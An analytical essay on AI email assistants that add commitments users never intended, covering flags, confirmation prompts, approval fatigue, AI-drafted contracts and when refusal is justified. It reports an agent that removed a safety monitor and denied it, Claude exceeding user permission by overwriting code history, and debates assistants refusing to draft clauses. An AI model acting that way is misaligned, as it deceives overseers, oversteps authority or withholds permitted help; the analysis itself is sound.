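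The assistant could also soften the wording, but that could lose Maya a job she wants. "Subject to contract" would protect her from the revisions clause, but it would leave both sides uncommitted, so her client could still hire someone else. Her client asked for delivery by 30 June, and "I hope to finish by 30 June" arguably doesn't accept that deadline, so a cautious client might look for a designer who will. Softening also doesn't fix the false number. Maya knows she hasn't built six clinic sites, so "I think I've built six clinic sites" is still untrue.

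Softening a commitment changes what the user said, just as adding one does. If Maya had meant to guarantee the date, writing that she hoped to meet it would understate her commitment. An assistant should therefore soften a commitment only when the user has shown some doubt about it, and should flag the change.

Automatic rewriting has the same problem. Tang and colleagues had small models rewrite their own flagged replies, which lowered the failure rate from 45.9% to 3.4% when the chatbots had no tools. This worked because the system knew what the chatbot could do. An assistant doesn't know what Maya is willing to do, so the best remedy for the revisions clause is probably a note with an easy way to delete the sentence.

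### How many flags would be right

The value of a flag depends on how common added commitments are. The following sum is illustrative, with invented rates. Suppose that 5 of every 100 drafts contain an added commitment. A detector catches 90% of those, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95 drafts:

- correct flags: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- wrong flags: 0.10 × 95 = 9.5

Only about a third of the flags (4.5 of 14) are correct, even though the detector sounds accurate. Catching every added commitment would barely change that share, but reducing wrong flags from 10% to 2% of the drafts without one would raise it to about 70%.

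The share also rises quickly if added commitments are more common, reaching about 79% for the original detector if 30 drafts in 100 have one. The 5% rate could be too low, judging by the medical drafts that offered more follow-up than clinicians did. About 5% of the Enron sentences that Azarbonyad and colleagues labelled were commitments, but that counts sentences, not whole emails, and the employees had written those commitments themselves.

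Wrong flags take up very little time. If Maya gets about nine of them in 100 drafts and needs ten seconds to dismiss each one, she loses a minute and a half, which is worth it if the flags save her from one unwanted round of revisions. The bigger problem is that she may stop reading them. Even some correct flags will seem pointless to her, because she would have been happy to make the promise anyway.

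Interrupting people only for things that matter can limit this flag fatigue. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) took this approach to incoming mail, with a program that estimated how critical each message was to help decide whether to alert the user. A draft checker could likewise prominently flag a promise of unlimited work or a changed price and ignore "I'll let you know". The assistant will sometimes misjudge what matters, so Maya should be able to see the full list.

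The absence of a flag can also mislead people. In the illustrative calculation, 86 drafts get no flag, and each has only about a one in 170 chance of containing an added commitment. Users would have some reason to relax, but they might stop reading altogether and miss problems the checker doesn't cover. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, found signs that people monitored their results less closely when AI features were available. Its participants were paid to finish a task and faced no consequences for a poor email, so people may be more careful with their own mail.

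### Flags that sound like legal advice

"Neither you nor the client mentioned revisions" describes the draft, while "This clause could oblige you to work indefinitely without extra pay" interprets the clause, and Maya may take it as a legal opinion. The interpretation might also be wrong, since a court could read the clause as requiring only reasonable revisions. Many US states restrict who may give legal advice, which gives providers another reason to be cautious. English law reserves only certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people.

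But the second sentence is more useful to someone who hasn't thought about the consequences. A reasonable compromise is to state the practical effect, such as "This doesn't limit the number of revisions," without predicting what a court would do. Maya can then decide whether she wants a limit.

An assistant that flags only what it considers a bad deal has to judge the deal, and it may not judge equally well for everyone. Snell asked ChatGPT to help fictional clients with a commercial lease and found that it recommended renegotiation less often to individuals than to companies or nonprofits. Checking only whether a statement has a source leaves less room for this kind of bias, although ranking the flags by importance would bring some of it back.

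### If the user ignores a flag

A saved flag could become evidence in a dispute. If Maya read the flag and sent the email anyway, she can't say she was mistaken about the clause, because she knew it was there. She would then lose her best argument under German law, which depends on her having had a definite wrong belief about what the email said.

If she dismissed the note without reading it, she could still say she believed the email was a simple yes. But an American court would have stronger evidence of conscious ignorance than if she had only skimmed the draft, because she had dismissed a warning that something needed attention. She could answer that most of the assistant's flags were wrong and that people reasonably learn to ignore such warnings. That argument is stronger if the flag was vague than if it quoted the clause. In England the flag would probably make no difference to the contract,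 because her plea of mistake depends on what the client knew, and the client never saw it.

Ignoring the note that flags the clinic sites is more dangerous. If Maya reads it and still sends the claim of six sites, she commits fraud, and the saved note would help to prove it. If she dismisses it without reading it because she suspects it will spoil a flattering email, a court could find that she deliberately avoided learning the truth, which is no better than knowing it.

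## Confirming intent before a message goes out

A confirmation question is harder to ignore than a note beside a draft, because the message can't go out until the user answers.

### What the question should contain

Suppose the assistant shows Maya a box that reads "Send?" and she clicks yes. Her click shows that she wanted an email to go out, but not that she knew about the revisions, because the box would look the same if the email promised nothing. To show that she agreed to a particular commitment, the question has to state it in plain words. It should also say who will receive the promise, since a reply meant for one client can easily go to everyone copied on the thread. And it needs another answer that she could realistically choose. For Maya's email, the box might read:

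> Your reply goes to the client only. It commits you to:
>
> - building the website for £4,000
> - delivering it by 30 June
> - revising it until the client is satisfied (you didn't ask for this)
>
> Send as written / Send without the revisions promise / Edit / Don't send

The second button matters most. If Maya could only send or cancel, she would have to delay accepting the job to remove one clause, and if she were in a hurry she would probably press "Send". Pressing it would be weak evidence that she endorsed the clause.

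EU consumer law already requires something similar from online shops. The button that places an order must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay", and if the wording is vaguer, the consumer isn't bound by the order. *Fuhrmann-2* (2022) concerned a hotel reservation made with a button marked "complete booking". The EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button determine whether it is clear enough. This rule doesn't protect Maya, who is selling her services, but the reason for it applies to her too, because people often click a button without reading the text around it.

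The list should follow the wording of the final email closely. If the assistant summarised the clause as "standard revisions", Maya would be confirming something that wasn't in the email. Quoting the clause avoids this. Assistants can also misreport what they have done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it, though a loose summary is a much more likely problem in an email program. If the text changes after Maya confirms it, the assistant needs to ask again.

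### OpenAI's rules on asking first

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that an assistant acting for people has to fill in details on its own while controlling its effects on the world. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, listed sending emails as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. It said the assistant should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones.

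It also required a "scope of autonomy" that the assistant and the user both understood. The scope defined which tasks the assistant could take on, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether they are right, so that one question covers several bookings.

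If the user's intent was unclear or the user might have made a mistake, the assistant was supposed to lean towards asking before doing anything with serious consequences. But OpenAI also warned that making users confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

Under these rules, the assistant might not have asked Maya about the revisions clause. "Say yes, sound keen" makes it clear that she wants the job, so the assistant may see nothing to ask about. Under the 2025 version, it was also supposed to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and an average designer might well offer revisions. A better reason to ask is that the draft makes a commitment that wasn't in her instruction.

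OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, compares the new version with August's. The new version requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden users more than their request naturally implies. If a promise counts as a side effect of sending an email, a user who tells the assistant to "say yes" has let it accept the request, but has hardly let it promise unlimited work.

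The rule on side effects also moved from the "root" level, which no instruction can override, to the "user" level, which an explicit user instruction can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, was sad to see this change but considers the two versions similar overall. He quotes a passage saying that the model can mention that a user might later regret an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Likewise, an assistant that expects Maya to agree to revisions because she usually does shouldn't treat her as having agreed.

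The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company says its models do not yet fully reflect it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### What email assistants do by default

Google's drafting tools show the user a draft, which the user then sends or approves. Google's announcements don't mention any step that lists what the email promises, so the user is in effect asked only whether to send it.

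Claude asks for approval before it sends from Gmail unless Auto mode is on. In a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three paid plans from the following week. The update doesn't mention email specifically, but if the new default covers the Gmail connection, some people will send unreviewed messages even though they never turned approvals off. Courts would then have less reason to say that a user like Maya took the risk by turning approvals off, although she could still turn them on.

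The automated check in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, may not help when an assistant adds commitments to a person's messages. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Nearly every email is irreversible and goes to someone else, so blocking on those grounds would stop almost all email. A check that blocked only emails that seem dangerous could miss a friendly promise of revisions.

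### How people answer repeated questions

Researchers studied habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps appearing, long before AI assistants existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through a quarter or fewer of the malware and phishing warnings. So people don't ignore every warning, and the design may matter a good deal. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated warnings, and found that activity in visual areas fell sharply at the second viewing, but fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

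The best recent figures on approval come from programmers, whose assistants ask permission before running commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the commands are safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The rise could also mean that newer models propose fewer commands worth refusing.

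Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapping one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests.

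The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks fewer questions. Maya would probably read an email to her own client more carefully. But most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session, so habituation explains only part of the problem. The physicians who missed most of the errors in AI drafts weren't paying enough attention either, and they had only 18 drafts to review.

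Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some users may simply want a different plan, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the user will get. A list of the promises in an email is more like a plan than a command, so people may read it more carefully than a "Send?" box.

The automated check did far better than the testers, but it can't replace Maya's answer. Deleting a company's data is harmful for any user, but only Maya can say whether she wants to offer unlimited revisions. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, Anthropic's earlier check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't authorise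 Claude to overwrite the project's history. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating "say yes" as permission to add the revisions clause.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule can help an assistant decide. Let *p* be the chance that a message contains a commitment the user doesn't intend, *L* the loss if it goes out, *c* the share of such errors that a question would catch, and *k* the cost of asking. The assistant should ask when:

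*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

The table uses invented figures:

| Message | Chance of an unintended commitment | Loss | Share caught | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a new job | 2% | £2,000 | 50% | £20 |
| Routine note | 0.1% | £20 | 50% | 1p |
| Accepting a new job, after many needless questions | 2% | £2,000 | 15% | £6 |

If Maya takes ten seconds to answer and her time is worth £40 an hour, each question costs her about 11p. The assistant should therefore ask about the new job but not about the routine note.

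The last row shows what happens if habituation lowers the catch rate in about the same proportion as in Anthropic's experiment, where it fell from 17% to 5%. The important question then saves £6 instead of £20. If fifty questions about routine notes caused that fall, they saved at most 50p in total, took more than £5 of Maya's time, and made the important question worth £14 less. That adds a loss of 28p per routine question, more than twice the value of the time each one took, so an assistant that counts only those ten seconds will ask too often.

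The assistant's questions are more useful if it first checks the draft for added commitments. If it asked only about flagged drafts, it would interrupt Maya about 14 times in 100 emails, at the rates in the earlier illustrative calculation. It could interrupt her less often by ignoring small promises.

Some users already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code work on all his own code without approval. But when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

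The loss also depends on how easily the user can undo the message. Maya can take back a counter-offer that the client hasn't accepted, but not an unqualified acceptance. Instead of asking her about each less urgent email, the assistant could wait an hour before sending it so that she has time to cancel it.

No assistant can know *p* or *L* precisely. A £2,000 loss might matter far more to a freelancer than to a large agency. The rule can still separate the new job from the routine note, because the savings differ by a factor of 2,000. For cases in between, the user can tell the assistant what matters to them.

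### Standing instructions

Maya could tell her assistant once, "Never agree to a price without me." It could then handle her other emails and check with her only when a message would settle a price. She would make the rule while thinking about how she wants to work, which is a better time to decide than when she is clearing her inbox. And because the assistant would rarely ask her to confirm, she would notice when it did.

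She would need to word the rule carefully. "Never agree to a price without me" wouldn't cover the revisions clause, because the fee stays at £4,000 however much extra work she does. "Never promise extra work without me" would cover it, but might also block an email offering to send a short timeline on Monday. She would probably have to adjust the rule after a week or two.

A standing instruction can also supply the missing content. If Maya says "offer three rounds of revisions unless I tell you otherwise", the assistant doesn't have to guess. The promise would be hers even in an email she never saw, because she had decided in advance to make it.

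Standing permissions are riskier than standing limits because people tend to make them too broad. Anthropic found that about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and that many of these rules allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets nearly any program run, because Python can start other programs. In email, "always send replies to this client" covers accepting a new contract as well as the routine messages it was meant to speed up. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broadest rules, and an email assistant could likewise refuse to treat general permission to reply as permission to make new commitments.

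A new instruction sometimes conflicts with an old one. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the new Model Spec: a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would take that request too far, so the model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or would rather wait. Similarly, if Maya normally stops at three rounds of revisions but writes "promise them whatever revisions they want", her assistant could ask, "You usually stop at three rounds. Do you want to make an exception for this client?"

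The new version also tells the model to separate what a user has said from what it has inferred. If Maya leaves generous revisions in two emails, the assistant might infer that she always approves of them, but she hasn't said so and may not have noticed them. The assistant could ask whether she wants a standing rule. A standing rule can also go out of date, for instance when she raises her prices. The October 2025 version required every scope of autonomy to have a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until the user confirmed a new one.

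A standing instruction protects Maya only if the assistant follows it. If the assistant sends an email that breaks the instruction, a client who doesn't know about it can probably still hold her to the email, even though a human assistant who ignored such a limit would have lacked actual authority to make the promise.

### The legal effect of confirming

Confirming a message makes the user's agreement more real, but it also makes the contract harder to get out of. If Maya reads the revisions line in the box and chooses "Send as written", she becomes the genuine author of that promise. She can then no longer say she was mistaken about the clause, just as she couldn't if she had read a flag about it.

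This trade-off usually favors the user. Maya gives up a plea that would probably have helped her only in Germany, but she can remove the clause before it harms her.

A confirmation question can leave a user who clicks from habit worse off than if the assistant had never asked. If Maya presses "Send as written" without reading the list, the question hasn't prevented the mistake, and the client can use the record of her click as evidence that she knew about the clause. The record would be fairer if the assistant saved exactly what the box displayed and how long it was open, so that a court could tell a considered answer from a one-second click.

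Maya would expose herself to a claim of fraud if she confirmed a statement she knew was false, just as she would if she ignored a flag about it. But a confirmation could help an honest sender. Suppose the head of a design agency sees the figure of six alongside its source, a project list the agency normally keeps up to date, and confirms it. If the list turns out to be wrong, the record of that confirmation would help prove reasonable belief under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act.

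The record would also help Maya if she chose "Send without the revisions promise" and the assistant sent the promise anyway. The client might still be able to enforce the promise, but Maya could show a German court clear proof of a mistake. She would also have much stronger evidence that the assistant's provider had failed to use reasonable care and skill.

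## Wording beyond the user's understanding

Asking users to confirm a promise works only if they understand it. Maya knows what revisions are, so she could have judged that clause if she had noticed it. Suppose instead that she wants her email to look more professional and tells her assistant, "add a proper legal paragraph". The assistant writes:

> The Designer shall indemnify and hold harmless the Client from and against any and all losses, liabilities, costs and expenses (including legal fees) arising out of or in connection with the Website.

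Indemnifying someone means promising to cover their losses. Maya doesn't know that, but she reads the paragraph, likes how official it looks, and wants to send it.

### What the clause would cost

A month after the launch, criminals break into the clinic's site through a fault in a popular booking tool that Maya chose. The clinic loses £6,000 in bookings and spends £2,500 on lawyers and repairs. Without the indemnity, Maya would probably owe nothing, because she did her work with reasonable care. Under the indemnity, the clinic could claim £8,500 from her, more than twice her fee. Her insurance might not cover the claim, since professional policies often exclude liabilities that the policyholder took on only by contract.

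In plain words, the paragraph might read:

> If you lose money because of anything to do with the website, I will pay you back, including your legal fees. There is no upper limit, and I will pay even if the loss isn't my fault.

Maya would probably delete the plain version as soon as she read it, but it may not mean quite the same as the original. English courts are reluctant to make one side pay for losses caused by the other side's carelessness unless the wording is very clear. Maya could use that argument against the original paragraph, but the words "it doesn't have to be my fault" would weaken her case. An assistant that puts legal text into plain words has to settle questions like this, and should tell the user when it has.

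The assistant could also suggest a narrower promise, such as "If someone sues you because I copied their work, I will cover the cost, up to £4,000."

### Contracts written by AI

Language models sometimes add indemnities that nobody requested. In June 2023, Williams had GPT-4 write 13 kinds of contract from short, plain requests for *Generative Contracts*. One request named a company, an engineering consultant, the state of California and a rate of $200 an hour. The resulting contract required each side to cover the other's losses from any breach of its "representations and warranties", with no upper limit. But the contract had no section of representations and warranties, so it is hard to tell what the indemnity covered. It also called the consultant Alice Brown instead of Alice Apple. A lay reader could easily spot the wrong name but would be unlikely to notice the problem with the indemnity.

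Williams judged the contracts usable and almost certainly enforceable, though worse than a lawyer's. Today's models presumably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help a user who can't understand a well-drafted indemnity clause.

The same article has a good example of an explanation. An imaginary buyer and seller of a used car ask GPT-4 about a clause under which the buyer takes the car "as is". GPT-4 answers that if the car breaks down, the buyer can't ask the seller to pay for repairs. When they ask for a clause that is better for the buyer, it suggests a 30-day warranty capped at $1,000. But Williams wrote both people's questions, so the example doesn't show whether real buyers would think to ask, or would understand the answer.

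GPT-4 also told them that the clause was standard in used car sales. That was true, but it could reassure people who ought to object. Such advice may also be more reassuring for some users than for others. In Snell's lease test, GPT-4 Turbo rated 30 clauses from 0 (accept) to 100 (renegotiate), and its scores averaged 3 to 4 points lower for an individual than for a company or nonprofit. The gap is small, the model is old, and Snell didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

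### How well people understand legal language

Contracts are hard to read partly because lawyers write them badly. In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found that contracts contain far more rare words, passive verbs and clauses nested inside other clauses than ordinary English does. In two experiments with 184 people, readers understood and remembered passages better without these features. Nested clauses impaired memory the most. The same researchers reported in 2023 that American lawyers also understood simplified contracts better, and thought them as enforceable as the originals.

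Plain wording doesn't always make a text easy to understand. When Masson and Waldron tested rewritten contracts on non-experts in 1994, understanding improved with simpler words and sentences but remained low. They suspected that some legal ideas are difficult in themselves or conflict with what people already believe.

The phrase "hold harmless" in an indemnity is jargon, and a plain version can replace it. But many people assume that they pay only for damage they cause, and they may read even a plain indemnity that way.

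### Four responses

An assistant that suspects Maya doesn't understand the paragraph could do any of four things, each more restrictive than the last:

1. Write the legal paragraph and explain it beside the draft.
2. Write the promise in plain words.
3. Ask her what the paragraph means before sending it.
4. Decline to include it until she can answer.

The first gives Maya exactly what she asked for, but she may skip the explanation. Williams cites research in which only one or two of every 1,000 online shoppers read the software licence they were agreeing to. The second puts the explanation in the email itself, where the client can understand it too. This approach won't work if the client insists on its own form.

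For the third, asking about an event, such as "If hackers break into the site and the clinic loses £6,000, who pays?", works better than asking "Do you understand this?", because nearly everyone will say yes to that. If Maya answers "the clinic, I suppose", her answer shows what the assistant needs to explain.

Doctors use a similar method when they ask patients to repeat what they have heard about an operation before consenting to it. In a 2010 trial at US veterans' hospitals, patients who did this scored 71% on a test of understanding, against 68% for those who had the usual conversation. A question about one specific clause might improve understanding more, but no known study has tested this on AI-drafted agreements.

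### The case for refusing

A person genuinely authors a message only if they know what it commits them to, and Maya doesn't. She can read the paragraph, but if she thinks it is a polite formality, she hasn't decided to insure a dental clinic.

Her client, the clinic, may decide not to buy its own insurance if it believes Maya will cover its losses. If she can't pay £8,500 when the site is hacked, the clinic will have relied on a promise worth very little. An assistant that writes the paragraph for someone who plainly doesn't understand it has helped to mislead the clinic, even though nobody lied.

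AI has also removed an obstacle that used to protect people. Someone who couldn't write an indemnity once had to find a template, pay a lawyer or leave it out, and a lawyer would probably have asked why they wanted it. Now an AI assistant can write one in seconds. Maya would lose little if the assistant refused, since she could still accept the job and could have the paragraph as soon as she understood it.

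### The case against refusing

People often sign documents they don't fully understand, and it is often sensible to do so. A couple buying a house rely on their solicitor to tell them whether the mortgage deed is normal. An assistant that refused to help anyone who couldn't explain their own documents would demand more of its users than lawyers demand of their clients.

A refusal would also do the most harm to people who have little education or are using a second language, because they are the most likely to fail the test and the least likely to have other help. Williams cites a 2022 report that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of them, the alternative to an AI-written contract is an unwritten agreement. A user who is refused might also copy a worse clause from a website, with no explanation.

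Adults are also entitled to take risks. Maya might understand only that she will pay if something goes wrong, and accept that because a dental clinic would look good in her portfolio. She couldn't define "hold harmless", but she would know roughly what she was risking.

These objections rule out a general policy of refusal. They are weaker against asking the user a single question, because people can't choose a risk they don't know exists. If Maya believes the clinic would bear the loss from a hack, the assistant isn't respecting a choice she made by writing the clause without comment.

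### Translation and disability aids

A cleaner who speaks little English dictates an acceptance in Portuguese: two hours every Friday, £40, and she brings her own materials. Her assistant sends it in English. She couldn't explain the English, but every promise in it is hers, so her understanding of the English text is the wrong thing to test. The assistant should ask any questions in Portuguese, and it could send both versions so that the client can check the translation.

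Disability aids support the same conclusion. Someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may understand an agreement well but struggle to put it into words. Asking them to explain the clause would test their speech more than their understanding. The assistant could instead describe the hacked website and let them choose between "I pay" and "the clinic pays". But an aid that expands three words into a paragraph can add promises, as Maya's assistant did, so its users need the same check for added commitments as everyone else.

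### Where the law wants a person's own words

English law sometimes requires a person's own words. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction 57AC (Witness Evidence at Trial)* (2022) makes witnesses in the Business and Property Courts sign a confirmation that their trial statement contains only their personal knowledge and recollection, "in my own words". If a party breaks the rules, the judge can strike out the statement or order the witness to give evidence orally.

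A lawyer may still draft the statement from interview notes, but in as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly going over a draft can corrupt the witness's memory. The problem is older than AI, and TLT's *The future of witness statements in the Business and Property Courts* quotes a 2019 working group that blamed "the polishing of numerous drafts" for statements far from what witnesses would say themselves.

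The rule doesn't exclude people who don't speak English or can't write. Witnesses may use any language they speak well enough to be cross-examined in, and a separate procedure covers those who can't read or sign.

In February, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) suggested that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate a trial statement's content or rephrase the witness's evidence. The declaration would not cover spelling checks, transcription or accessibility software. The council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, also suggested allowing machine translation if the other side could check it.

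The final report followed in October. It recommends a declaration that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of a witness statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their own arguments because they are already professionally responsible for them. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* describes uncertainty about what "influenced" means, since even routine preparation might count.

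The Civil Justice Council notes that courts in New South Wales require a statement that AI did not generate an affidavit's content, while courts in Singapore allow AI and expect users to check the accuracy of its output.

These rules are a poor model for Maya's email. A court wants the witness's own words because it is judging a memory, and rewording can change what the witness seems to remember, or actually remembers. Maya is making promises in her email, and she can do that in words she didn't write if she understands them.

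### Signers at a special disadvantage

The law comes closer to requiring understanding when one side exploits the other's lack of it. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English mortgaged a property to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability was capped at $50,000, but it was unlimited, and the bank later claimed about $240,000. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble and didn't tell them.

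The High Court of Australia set the mortgage aside. The couple were at a special disadvantage, meaning one that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests, and this was evident enough to the bank that it was unfair to take their signatures without making sure they understood. Ignorance alone would not have been enough. Maya couldn't use this rule, because her client had no reason to think she was at such a disadvantage. She also couldn't rely on *non est factum*, since she sent the email she meant to send.

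English law has a more practical answer for people who guarantee a spouse's business debts. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords held that a bank should normally make sure a solicitor has explained the risks to such a person, face to face and in non-technical language. A solicitor who thinks the deal unwise should say so but leave the decision to the client, and should stop acting only when the client is obviously being grievously wronged. This approach also suits an AI assistant well, because it protects people who don't understand a document without preventing them from signing it.

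### Matching the response to the stakes

| What the user could lose | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Little | A clause choosing English law for a small job between two English businesses | Write it and explain it in a line |
| Up to about the fee | A refund if the site is late | Write it in plain words |
| Much more than the fee, or an unlimited amount | The indemnity | Use plain words and ask who pays in one realistic case |
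| A home or a livelihood | A personal guarantee of a company's debts | Ask the same kind of question, suggest legal advice, and don't send it while the user still gets the answer wrong |

If Maya answers the question about hackers correctly, the assistant should write the indemnity, even if it thinks she is being unwise. If she answers incorrectly, the assistant can explain and ask once more.

Even in the last row, the assistant can decline only to send the guarantee. It can still write the rest of the email and give the user the text to take to an adviser. If the user can't afford an adviser, the assistant should name free sources of advice, because telling them to consult a lawyer would not help them.
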